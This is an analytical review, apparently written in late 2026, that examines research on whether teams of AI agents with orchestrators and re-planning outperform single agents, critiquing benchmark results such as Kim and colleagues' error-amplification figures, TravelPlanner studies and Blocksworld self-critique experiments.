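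The designs may not have had equal resources. Kim and colleagues state that all of them had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But they also report that single agents achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as orchestrated teams, with nearly the same success rate. Both statements can be true only if the researchers counted tokens differently in each. The step limits also differed. A single agent could take 10 steps, while three subagents with three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45.

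If the teams had more computation than the single agent, part of their gain on Finance Agent may come from that and not from dividing the work. The PlanCraft result would also count more strongly against teams, since they lost despite the extra computation.

Besides using more tokens, dividing the work can clutter the orchestrator's context, the text that the model rereads at every turn. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an engineer's article on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes an orchestrator that checked on a subagent by fetching its raw transcript. The transcript then stayed in the orchestrator's context, whether or not it was still useful. Such clutter can affect every later decision, even after the developer has paid for the tokens. A travel planner, for example, could be deciding which flight to change while rereading pages of hotel search results.

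### What "17 times the errors" means

According to the abstract of the paper by Kim and colleagues, designs without central verification tend to spread errors further. The paper gives an error amplification of 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for debating peers and 4.4 with an orchestrator, where a single agent counts as 1. Kim and colleagues estimate these factors from the tokens in the execution traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

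They define a second measure that does count failed tasks:

amplification = (share of tasks the team fails) ÷ (share of tasks the single agent fails)

By this measure, the reported amplification is about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have come near 17, because single agents failed about 53% of tasks on the four original benchmarks, so even a team that failed every task would score only 1.9. Applying the definition to the average success rates on those benchmarks gives about 1.2 for independent agents and 1.0 with an orchestrator. The independent design is also an unusually weak baseline, because it combines the agents' answers without a vote.

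There is better evidence that an orchestrator catches some mistakes. Errors from forgetting an established fact fell from 16–25% with single agents to 8.3% with an orchestrator, and self-contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9.1%. Coordination introduced a new kind of error, such as misread messages, at a rate of 1.8%, compared with 12.4% in the hybrid design, which has additional channels.

### The 45% threshold

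Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 260 results. Its best-known product is a threshold: once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents brings little or makes things worse. The relevant part of the formula is

effect of more agents ≈ (0.040 − 0.236 · P) · log(1 + n)

where n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The bracket reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

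The general idea is plausible, since an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less room for improvement. The exact figure is much less certain. The 0.040 estimate has a confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the data don't establish even whether the true value is positive or negative, and the threshold depends on that value.

Results from the same benchmark are not independent, so Kim and colleagues repeated their significance tests with the results grouped by benchmark. In their conclusion, they cite p = 0.004 from this stricter test as confirmation of falling returns. But in their detailed results, that value belongs to another coefficient, which shows only that tasks that are easy for a single agent tend to be easy for teams too. The coefficient for falling returns, the −0.236 above, has p = 0.105 in the stricter test.

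The threshold matched the outcome in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but a developer still couldn't have used it to decide whether to add an orchestrator. On Terminal-Bench, single agents averaged 34%, well below the threshold, and orchestrated teams did worse.

The full formula accounts for about 37% of the variation in success rates among results held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). Most of that has little to do with coordination, since a simpler version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360. The full formula is more useful for choosing among the five designs on familiar benchmarks, where it picked the best one in 87% of held-back cases, compared with 20% for random choice.

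The formula was less accurate for models it hadn't been fitted to. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the 100 tasks of BrowseComp-Plus. The formula predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it was best for none. An orchestrator raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 45% to 48%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 34% to 48%. The weaker single agents gained more, as expected if the benefit of a team shrinks as the single agent improves. But the older models had gained nothing on average from an orchestrator on this benchmark, so newer models don't always benefit less from teams.

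In a smaller experiment, also on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies and tried the strong one in each position. For all three companies, the team did better with the strong model as the subagents and the weak one as the orchestrator. The differences were only 2 to 5 points, so this is a hint at most for developers who mix models to save money, but it goes against the common habit of reserving the best model for the orchestrator.

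### A planner and an executor on business software

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of two, using newer models. The single agent works in a terminal, where it writes commands that read and change records in business software. In the two-agent version, a planner first explores the system and writes a structured plan, and an executor carries it out. The planner and executor use the same model and tools. The 729 tasks come from ServiceNow (IT support), GitLab (software development) and ERPNext (orders, stock and accounts). Each cell below gives the success rate and average cost per task.

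| Model | Platform | Single agent | Planner and executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | ServiceNow | 73.6%, $0.78 | 71.5%, $1.13 |
| | GitLab | 76.5%, $0.28 | 80.8%, $0.36 |
| | ERPNext | 67.6%, $0.46 | 74.4%, $0.68 |
| | **All tasks** | **72.7%, $0.56** | **74.8%, $0.80** |
| Opus 4.6 | ServiceNow | 79.1%, $1.94 | 79.7%, $1.68 |
| | GitLab | 80.2%, $0.50 | 76.1%, $0.63 |
| | ERPNext | 76.8%, $0.72 | 79.7%, $1.72 |
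| | **All tasks** | **78.7%, $1.22** | **78.8%, $1.41** |

With Sonnet, the weaker model, the planner raised the overall score by 2 points and the cost by 43%. With Opus, it added nothing to the score and raised the cost by 16%. Bechard and colleagues conclude that the planner mostly makes up for a model's weaknesses and that a stronger model does the planning itself. That may be right, but most of the differences are small, and the standard error for one system on all 729 tasks is about 1.5 points. On GitLab, the planner raised the score by 4 points with one model and lowered it by 4 with the other, which looks more like noise than a pattern.

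The gain on ERPNext with Sonnet is the most convincing. The version with a planner succeeded on 24 tasks that the single agent failed. Since the net gain was about 14 tasks, it must also have failed about ten that the single agent solved. Thirteen of the 24 were hard tasks, which typically require several linked records with settings that are easy to get wrong. For example, setting the ERPNext field "so_required" to 1 allows invoices without a sales order, despite the field's name. A planner that looks up what the fields mean before anyone changes a record can discover this, whereas a single agent that alternates between exploring and acting is more likely to miss it. The benefit here comes from investigating first, which a developer could presumably instruct a single agent to do too.

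Another experiment in the same paper found that a better tool and a better model together helped more on these tasks than adding a planner, which gained 2 points. Bechard and colleagues replaced the terminal with a single general-purpose tool that can send any request to the platform. With it, one Sonnet agent solved 73.5% of the tasks at $0.15 each, and one Opus agent solved 79.2% at $0.25. The single Opus agent beat the Sonnet team by more than 4 points at less than a third of the cost.

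However, most of the tasks take only a handful of requests to one platform, so they need little planning. Bechard and colleagues list longer tasks that span several platforms as future work.

### How much depends on the way a team is built

Both experiments tested one implementation of each design, and implementations of the same design can perform very differently. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) compared nine software frameworks for building agent teams, using the same underlying model in most of the tests. The slowest framework took 62 times as long as a direct call to the model, and the fastest took 1.1 times as long. When they built a stripped-down version of the slowest framework's design, most of the delay disappeared, so most of it came from the implementation rather than the design.

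In one demonstration, Orogat and colleagues used agents for planning, flights, hotels and the budget to arrange a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500. All versions ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In LangGraph, where the developer had fixed the order of the steps, the task took 4 model calls and 183 tokens. In CrewAI, where the planner delegated to the other roles during the run, it took 7 calls and 3,140 tokens, 17 times as many, partly because CrewAI calls the model again after every tool result. Orogat and colleagues give this example to show costs and don't score the resulting plans, so we can't judge from it whether the delegation was worth the money.

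Small design choices affected the results as well as the costs. In one LangGraph set-up, the agent never used the search tool when the instruction presented it as optional, and it produced no valid plan. An instruction that named the tool as the way to get prices solved the problem. Asking the model to write a plan first changed accuracy by between −32 and +16 points, depending on the model and the format. The big losses came from plans that broke the required format rather than from bad reasoning. In tests with many agents, the rate of successful coordination ranged from under 30% to over 90%, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

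Such differences are larger than most of the gaps between single agents and teams in Kim and colleagues' table. They also used the same untuned prompts for every design, and they acknowledge that tuning could change the results. With better prompts, a comparison between a team and a single agent might reverse in either direction.

### Anthropic's two recommendations

Anthropic's published advice on dividing work among agents seems mixed. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes the system behind Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent plans the research and sends out subagents that search in parallel. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal set of research tasks. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying scores.

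The same account suggests that much of the gain came from using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. A team therefore used nearly 4 times as many as a single agent, close to the ratio of turns that Kim and colleagues found.

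The team may have won because it divided the work or because it used more tokens. Anthropic argues that the two go together. Each subagent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), so a team can read far more than one agent could hold. This argument is a good one for research, where reading more usually helps. But Anthropic reported no result for a single agent with the same token budget, such as one that summarised its notes and carried on, so the size of the benefit from dividing the work remains unknown. Anthropic also warned that teams are poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

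Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised developers to consider moving subagents' work back into the main agent. It says that using fewer subagents, and having the agent load context and tools only when it needs them, can improve quality and reduce cost and delay. According to Cornelißen's German news report, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), the advice is aimed at systems that mirror a company's organisation chart, with separate subagents for invoices, shipping and returns, each built by a different team. In these systems, details get lost whenever one agent summarises its work for the next, the teams' instructions contradict each other, and each team measures its own subagent while nobody measures the whole system.

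The evidence for the newer advice is thinner than for the older. It comes from Anthropic's work with unnamed customers, one of whom measured about twice the speed after the change. The advice also promotes two Anthropic features, Skills (written instructions that an agent opens when relevant) and tool search. But these features do weaken one argument for specialists, because an agent that can look up the right tool when it needs it no longer has to be split into several agents just because it has many tools.

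The two recommendations concern different ways of dividing work, so they conflict less than they seem to. The research system splits a question into searches that run in parallel and combines the results once. The company systems pass one customer's case from agent to agent, so they lose information at every step and gain little from working in parallel. Anthropic still recommends subagents for some jobs. The examples in its guide for programmers, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, are side tasks such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can do that without information about the whole project, and the main agent gets the answer without the files the subagent had to read.

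Work that divides into independent parts can support much bigger teams. Course slides from UT Austin describe an experiment in which 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks. The compiler could build the Linux operating system, but its programs ran less efficiently than those from an established compiler with optimisations switched off. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, for just under $20,000. The experiment had no single-agent comparison. The slides recommend parallel subagents for components that are independent, have fixed interfaces and can each be tested separately. The flight and the hotel in the $900 trip don't meet that standard, because they share a budget.

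## Does an orchestrator that re-thinks beat a fixed workflow?

Re-planning helps a great deal when something outside the model reports that a plan has failed. It is much less clear whether it helps when the orchestrator has to detect the failure itself. In the best-controlled experiment so far, switching off re-planning lowered the success rate by 31 to 34 percentage points, but a separate program reported the failures to the system. In the most direct comparison with a fixed order of steps, which used travel planning, the re-planning orchestrator had an advantage of one trip in 80 with one model and eight in 80 with another. The largest published lead, 77% against 24%, comes from a study that did not test a fixed workflow.

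### Toyota's trip planner

In *Agentic AI for Trip Planning Optimization Application* (2026), Chen, Moradipari and colleagues, from Toyota and Arizona State University, describe an assistant for drivers who want to run errands on the way somewhere and lose as little time as possible. For an itinerary with stops p(1) to p(T), the system tries to minimise

cost = Σ [ travel time from p(t) to p(t+1) + time spent at p(t) ], for t = 1 to T − 1

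The time at a stop depends on how busy the place is:

time = B + (b / 100) · B

where B is the basic time for that kind of place and b is an index of how crowded it is at that hour. A café has a basic time of 5 minutes, so with an index of 66 a coffee takes about 8.3 minutes. The plan must also include every kind of stop that the driver asked for, respect opening hours and stay within the battery's range.

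An in-vehicle agent turns the driver's request into a clear query, and the orchestrator splits it up. A traffic agent looks up travel times, a separate agent for each kind of place reports how long a visit takes, and a calculation agent adds up the times and compares routes. The orchestrator has instructions to re-think when it detects an inconsistency or an infeasible plan. Chen and colleagues say this makes the system more robust than a static workflow.

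Chen and colleagues test it on their own benchmark, TOP (Trip-planning Optimization Problems). Each of TOP's 500 questions has one correct answer, whereas TravelPlanner accepts any plan that meets the constraints. To build TOP, they stored the travel times between 50 places at four times of day, wrote 16 question templates, filled them with random places and times, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the results. For each template they wrote a program that computes the answer, if necessary by going through the possible itineraries. Easy questions mostly ask for a single fact, such as a driving time. Typical medium questions ask for the total time of a given itinerary, the faster of two routes or the best time to leave. Hard questions require a complete plan with several stops and preferences. An answer must match exactly, so a valid trip that is a minute slower than the best one scores nothing.

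The three systems below all used GPT-4o with the same tools and data, and each had one attempt per question.

| Difficulty | Questions | Orchestrator and specialists | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 97% | 82% | 71% |
| Medium | 200 | 87% | 26% | 15% |
| Hard | 200 | 58% | 9% | 8.5% |
| **All** | **500** | **77.4%** | **30.4%** | **23.6%** |

With 500 questions, the standard error on each overall score is about two points, so luck can't explain gaps of this size. But the systems differ in several ways at once, and any of these differences could have produced the gaps.

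Swarm is a handoff system with no order of steps fixed in advance, although Chen and colleagues call it a "workflow-based" baseline. The comparison is therefore evidence for having a central orchestrator, but it doesn't test whether an orchestrator beats a fixed workflow.

Chen and colleagues also never ran their system without the instruction to re-think, and they don't report how often the orchestrator followed it. The results by difficulty give some reason to doubt that re-thinking was the main cause of the system's lead over the single agent. That lead was larger on medium questions (61 points) than on hard ones (49 points), yet many medium questions ask only for a sum or a comparison, so they contain no plan to revise. A specialist that adds up times carefully would help on those questions.

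The calculation agent may have helped on hard questions too. In the fastest plan for the paper's worked example, the driver walks to a café while the car charges for 35 minutes, so the coffee adds no time to the total. Chen and colleagues assign this reasoning to the calculation agent. A single agent without the same hint could easily count the coffee separately and miss the exact answer.

The same example contains the paper's only case of recovery. The driver wanted to go to "TYT Infor Lab", and the traffic agent reported that it couldn't find the place. The orchestrator told it to list the names in the database and choose the closest, which was TyT Information Lab, and planning continued. Chen and colleagues argue that Swarm would probably have repeated the failed search until time ran out, but they don't report a run in which it did. The recovery began with an explicit error, so the example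 doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have detected a silent fault like the $920 total. A single agent with the same tool could have received the same error, and a prompt warning it about failed lookups might have been enough for it to recover.

TOP comes with fixed workflows, the programs that computed its correct answers. Chen and colleagues point out that these can't replace a planner, because each handles only its own template and can't interpret free wording. But a language model could read the question, choose one of the 16 templates and fill in the places and times, and the program could do the rest. That fixed workflow would probably be very strong on this benchmark, and it is the most important baseline missing from the paper.

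The single agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are far better at multi-step calculation, so its 9% on hard questions is probably a poor guide to what a single agent could do in late 2026.

### A fixed order against an orchestrator

Ou and colleagues compared an orchestrator with a fixed workflow, using their travel planner on TravelPlanner requests. The fixed workflow is the system with the notebook described earlier, in which each specialist speaks once before the compiler writes the plan. In the other version, which also has the notebook, an orchestrator reads the conversation, reflects on the state of the task and chooses who speaks next. It can return to a specialist that has already spoken. The comparison also includes the original single agent from the TravelPlanner paper. The table adds the number of trips that each percentage implies.

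| | Single agent | Fixed order | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: valid plans | 1.25% (1) | 5% (4) | 6.25% (5) |
| GPT-4o: plans delivered | 91.25% (73) | 96.25% (77) | 83.75% (67) |
| Claude Sonnet 4: valid plans | 7.5% (6) | 15% (12) | 25% (20) |
| Claude Sonnet 4: plans delivered | 91.25% (73) | 96.25% (77) | 87.5% (70) |

As in the notebook experiment, the percentages fit a sample of 80 trips. The rates for individual commonsense constraints support this, since they fit a total of 640 constraint checks, or eight per trip.

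The orchestrator's advantage is one trip with GPT-4o, which is no evidence either way, and eight trips with Claude Sonnet 4. That eight-trip advantage is a difference of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +22 points if we treat the two versions as independent samples. However, both versions presumably planned the same trips, so a more sensitive test would use only the trips where one succeeded and the other failed. The p-value would be 0.008 if the orchestrator gained eight trips and lost none, but 0.08 if it gained 12 and lost four. Ou and colleagues don't report this split, so I would call the result promising but not established.

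The details fit the idea that going back resolves conflicts over a shared budget. With Claude Sonnet 4, 25 of the fixed-order plans and 26 of the orchestrated plans met every commonsense constraint, but only 12 of those 25 also met everything the user had asked for, compared with 20 of the 26. The gain therefore came almost entirely from the user's own constraints, which in this sample were mostly budgets. The rates for individual user-stated constraints fit a total of 93, or little more than one per trip. Since every TravelPlanner request includes a budget, most of these trips can't have had any other user-stated constraint.

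It also means the sample leaned heavily towards the easiest requests, and results on harder ones can be very different. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a coordinator that revises its plan using feedback from the agents carrying it out, and reports a final pass rate of 78.3% on easy requests and 36.8% on hard ones.

Ou and colleagues also counted how often the orchestrator returned to each specialist, and what share of the constraints in that specialist's area failed.

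| Specialist | Returns per trip | Failures, fixed order | Failures, orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 0.66 | 18.2% | 13.2% |
| Hotels | 0.63 | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Attractions | 0.08 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Restaurants | 0.03 | 3.9% | 6.3% |

Failures fell in transport and hotels, which the orchestrator revisited, and rose slightly in the two areas it left alone. This is what we would expect if re-planning helped, but there are only four areas, and transport and hotels had the most failures to begin with and so the most room to improve. The large drop in hotel failures may also partly reflect cheaper trips rather than better hotel choices, because the appendix lists budget compliance under hotels. If the shares cover only delivered plans, they may make the orchestrator look better than it is, because the trips it never finished were probably the difficult ones.

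Even if the improvement is real, re-planning may not have caused it. Ou and colleagues introduced the orchestrator and its self-reflection together. Their description of the full system also includes a critic that refines the finished plan with the compiler, whereas the fixed order, as they list it, ends with the compiler. If the critic worked only in the orchestrated version, that is a third difference. Returning to a specialist also isn't always re-planning, since the orchestrator may only be retrieving a missing detail.

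The orchestrator also left more travellers without a plan, because more conversations reached the step limit. With Claude Sonnet 4, undelivered plans rose from three to ten, while delivered plans that were invalid fell from 65 to 50. That trade-off suits someone who would book whatever arrives better than someone who wants a draft to correct by hand. Ou and colleagues interpret the lower delivery rate as a sign that the orchestrator is more selective about which plans it accepts, but some runs may just have gone on too long.

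The single agent did worst with both models, but the fixed team achieved much of the improvement over it without an orchestrator. With Claude Sonnet 4, the fixed team found six more valid plans than the single agent, and the orchestrator found eight more than the fixed team. With GPT-4o, those differences were three plans and one. The single agent was an older implementation with its own prompts, so comparisons with it don't measure the effect of teamwork alone.

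### Re-planning when a program reports the failure

The clearest test of re-planning comes from robotics. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model plans missions for trucks, robot arms, drones and other machines, and translates each mission into formal requirements. A program then searches for movements that carry out the plan and meet the requirements. If it finds none, it reports what went wrong, and the model revises the plan. The system allows three rounds in all.

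In one mission, two trucks must reach their destinations within 20 seconds and always stay at least a metre apart. Slightly simplified, the formal requirements are

□ (distance between the trucks ≥ 1 m)

◇[0, 20] (both trucks have arrived)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇[0, 20] means "at some moment in the first 20 seconds". The model's first plan sent the trucks along straight routes that crossed, and both would have reached the crossing at the same time. After the program reported this, the model sent one truck on a detour of about 37 metres. At one metre per second, that truck would have missed the deadline. After a second report, the model found two 20-metre routes that met both requirements.

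Dai and colleagues tested three models, running each of 28 missions five times per model, so every figure below comes from 140 runs. They counted a run as successful only if the movements satisfied the original mission, which they checked with scripts and by hand.

| Version | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.4% | 87.9% | 81.4% |
| No early check of the plan against the requirements | 73.6% | 73.6% | 78.6% |
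| Re-planning, but the model learns only that an error occurred | 65.0% | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| No re-planning | 42.1% | 54.3% | 50.0% |

This is direct evidence that re-planning helped, because everything else in the system stayed the same. How much it helped depended on the quality of the report. With GPT-5, a bare message that an error had occurred raised success by 9 points, and the detailed diagnosis added another 24. The results with Qwen3.7-Plus were similar. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the bare message accounted for two thirds of the gain.

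The version without re-planning also had fewer attempts, which could explain part of its deficit, but a rough calculation suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. If three fresh, independent attempts had each succeeded at this version's rate in the same scene, overall success would have been about 73%, 81% and 68% for the three models. That estimate is generous because some missions within a scene are harder than others, and the full system still beat it by 3, 7 and 13 points.

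The benefit of re-planning varied widely between scenes. In the scene with the two trucks, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded in 95% of runs with the full system and in none without re-planning. Giving it only an error message didn't help there. In a household scene, the same model succeeded in 95% of runs with or without re-planning, since its first plan usually worked. The average gain of about 30 points therefore depends on this mix of missions and isn't a reliable estimate for travel planning.

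Re-planning also sometimes led the model to ignore part of the user's request. When the program reported a collision, the model sometimes had the trucks drive one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. The new plan was safe and the program accepted it, but Dai and colleagues counted these runs as failures. With GPT-5, the program found acceptable movements in 91.4% of runs, but only 87.9% satisfied the original mission. A travel planner could likewise meet the budget by choosing a restaurant that serves no vegetarian food, and a checker that tests only the budget would approve the trip.

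Re-planning also worked in other robotics experiments where the failure was visible, though the design of some made this result almost inevitable. In *AEROS* (2026), a robot that re-planned after every step succeeded in all 100 trials, while one that followed its original plan succeeded in 70%. The experiment made alignment fail at a rate of 30%, so a robot that never adapted was bound to fail about that often. In *GAVEL* (2026), telling a small model how its invalid plan had failed raised success from 21.8% to 55.4% with Qwen3-4B and from 41.2% to 76.4% with Qwen3-8B. This took 3.4 and 2.7 model calls per task, respectively, so this comparison too doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

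*Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026) tested the division of work and the use of feedback separately, which neither of the travel studies did. The full system had a success rate of about 0.84. Replacing the hierarchy of agents with a single agent lowered it to 0.25, and keeping the hierarchy but removing the feedback that rewrites the agents' prompts lowered it to 0.47. Both components seem to matter, although rewriting an agent's instructions isn't the same as rewriting the plan. The version without feedback also did far less work, taking 32 seconds on average rather than 173.

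None of these experiments tests whether an orchestrator can detect a flawed plan. In Dai and colleagues' system, a program detects the problem and usually identifies the requirement and tasks involved. A travel planner would need a similar check on the budget before we could expect comparable gains.

### Re-planning on the web

Web agents are more like travel planners in this respect, because they rarely get an explicit signal from a website that a plan has failed. The gains in these studies are smaller or harder to interpret.

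Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WebDART*, tested a system with and without re-planning on long web tasks. The system uses one model, GPT-4o, to navigate a website, then extract information and finally analyse it. With re-planning on, the agent considers at every step whether what it has just seen calls for a different plan.

| Website | Success without re-planning | Success with re-planning | Navigation steps without | Navigation steps with |
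|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 18.8% | 26.5% | 32.9 | 18.2 |
| Reddit | 19.8% | 20.9% | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| Shop administration | 12.9% | 13.6% | 16.7 | 17.7 |
| GitLab | 9.4% | 11.1% | 23.3 | 21.2 |

Success rose noticeably only on the shopping site. The gains on the other three sites are so small that a task or two could account for them. The drop in steps on the shopping site is more striking. It happens because the agent often starts with a plan to visit every product page, then finds a price filter or a menu that shows 36 products at a time instead of 12. This re-planning takes advantage of new information, whereas the $920 trip needs a correction, and a system could be good at one but poor at the other.

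*Plan-and-Act* (2025) reports a larger gain. Its planner writes the steps and an executor carries them out on a website, which resembles an orchestrator with one specialist. Success on 165 tasks rose from 43.6% to 53.9% when the planner updated its plan after every step. But that planner had also been trained further on examples of re-planning, so the 10-point gain reflects both changes. Part of the benefit again comes from new information. For a task such as following a project's top contributor, only an updated plan can include the person's name.

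In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao examine the revised plans themselves. They ran agents on 104 tasks on live websites and compared the agents' plans with plans based on human annotations. A model judged whether the agent had completed each sub-goal. If a sub-goal kept failing, the agent could continue from its last success or start again with a new plan, but it could re-plan only once.

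With GPT-5-nano, re-planning made the plans less like the human ones. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1% when the model wrote its plans in ordinary English, and from 67.7% to 59.0% when it wrote them in PDDL, a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed more sub-goals and tasks after re-planning. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that a plan written after exploring a site is easier to carry out, even if it looks less like the one a person would write. That is plausible, since a person planning in advance doesn't know which buttons will fail.

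But part of the mismatch may come from how the agents re-planned. The prompt told them to list only the remaining steps if the original plan could be saved. Unless Aghzal and colleagues added the completed steps back before comparing the plans, those steps would count as missing. That would explain why missing steps in the PDDL plans rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

The improvement in completed tasks also needs some caution, because an agent that re-plans gets a second try at a task it was failing, and there was no comparison with an agent that simply tried again. The judge was GPT-5-nano itself, which agreed with human reviewers on 82% of 50 sampled sub-goal checks and 86% of 50 final results. Its errors affect both the decision to re-plan and the measured success. The gains also depended on the model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly benefited.

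Better plans could help these agents only to a limited extent. When Aghzal and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano the human plans, it completed only 36.4% of the tasks, often because it clicked on the wrong thing or repeated actions that had no effect. An orchestrator that rewrites the plan after such failures is changing a plan that was already correct.

### Re-thinking only after a failure

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) found no general advantage in reconsidering the plan after every step. The study compared an agent that chooses one tool call at a time with an agent that writes a complete plan and revises it only when a call fails. Both agents answered questions that required looking up and combining facts, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees.

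Otani and colleagues ran an unusually well-controlled experiment. Both agents had the same tools and examples. One was told to produce the whole plan and the other only the next action, but their prompts were otherwise identical. Both could make up to 30 tool calls and retry up to eight times after failures. They ran everything three times with four models on five sets of questions.

Step-by-step planning was more accurate than a full plan in nine of the 20 comparisons and less accurate in 11. On average, the full plan scored less than two points higher, but some differences were much larger. With step-by-step planning, Qwen3-235B did almost 10 points better on one set of questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did 15 to 17 points worse on two others. Step-by-step planning also usually needed two to three times as many input tokens.

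Gemini's losses seem to come from repetition, which was also the most common failure in the multi-agent logs discussed earlier. On one set of questions, it repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of tasks when it planned step by step and in 5.9% when it wrote full plans. When Otani and colleagues made the search tool return less, the figures rose to 66.9% and 13.9%. They suggest that writing out the rest of the plan makes the model reconsider the goal, while an agent that chooses only the next action tends to repeat the last one.

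This null result concerns how often to re-plan, since both agents could change course after a failure. Otani and colleagues point out that many earlier studies gave the full-plan agent no way to recover and attributed its failures to planning ahead. The same criticism applies to comparisons between orchestrators and fixed workflows, because a workflow that can retry a failed step is a much stronger competitor than one that can't.

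Otani and colleagues' agents had a clear signal, however, because a lookup that returns nothing counts as a failure. An agent that revises its plan only after a failed call would not change the $920 trip unless it also counted too high a total as a failure.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test of re-planning would compare versions of one travel planner that use the same model, specialists, tools, notebook and final check. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) takes a step in this direction. TravelPlanner's published baselines are single agents, so the paper runs its own method as a single agent too, to separate the effect of refining the plan from that of having a team.

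To separate an orchestrator's free choice of the next step from its ability to revise, the test needs at least four versions:

| | No revision after a failed check | Revision after a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed order** | Each specialist acts once | A written rule sends the plan back, for example to the flight search if the total is too high |
| **Orchestrator** | It chooses the order but can't reopen a finished part | It chooses what to reopen |

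The most important comparison is in the right-hand column. If the fixed order with a simple rule does as well as the orchestrator, then the benefit comes from checking and going back, and developers don't need a model to direct the process. If the orchestrator does better, its judgement about what to reopen justifies using a model. Each version that revises also needs a counterpart that uses the same number of tokens on fresh attempts and submits the first plan that passes the same check.

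The sample would have to be larger than the one Ou and colleagues used. Two independent groups would need about 250 trips each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the final pass rate from 15% to 25%. Running every version on the same trips would reduce that number, and repeating each trip several times would show whether re-planning makes success more consistent or only more frequent. Many of the trips should have several user-stated constraints, and some should have no valid plan.

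Finally, the researchers would need to record whether the first draft was faulty, whether the orchestrator detected the fault, what it changed, and whether the final plan still met the constraints that the first draft had satisfied. Without that record, a low score could mean either that the orchestrator missed the fault or that it detected the fault and made the plan worse.

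## Can a model tell when its own plan breaks a constraint?

A model can often tell when its plan breaks a constraint if someone has written out every rule and the model has to check the plan against them one step at a time. When Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, worked this way, its success rate on a set of planning puzzles rose from 50% to 89%. When it only had to review each plan as a whole, its success rate on similar puzzles rose by about one percentage point. There is much less evidence that models can catch violations of unstated constraints, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice, which are common in travel planning.

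To re-plan using self-critique, a model has to judge whether its plan is valid, say what is wrong with it, and use that criticism to write a better one. For the $920 trip, that means rejecting the plan, naming the $20 overspend and switching to the $380 flight. A model can be good at one of these skills and bad at another. It might correctly reject the trip but blame the hotel's minimum stay, and then replace a hotel that was fine.

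### GPT-4 and the blocks

Most of the experiments use Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in which a hand that holds one block at a time must rearrange stacks of blocks. Every action has preconditions. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Because the rules are exact, a program called VAL can determine whether a plan is valid.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested GPT-4 on 100 of these puzzles. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it and explained any fault. The loop ended when the judge approved a plan or after 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 40% of the puzzles with a single attempt, 55% with self-critique, and 88% with the same loop when VAL was the judge. Self-critique therefore produced less than a third of the gain that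 a reliable judge did, and part of its gain may come from the extra attempts.

The main problem was that GPT-4 approved too many invalid plans. It had accepted 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid (84%), and rejected only one of the 55 that were valid. The 84% probably overstates how likely GPT-4 was to approve a typical invalid plan, because the loop stopped at the first approval. GPT-4 replaced the invalid plans it caught, so those left at the end were mostly ones it had missed. For someone relying on the system, a more useful figure is the share of approved plans that were valid, which was 54 of 92 (59%).

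### Reviewing answers without outside feedback

In the same month, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported worse results on reasoning questions. The paper introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model revising its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then answered again.

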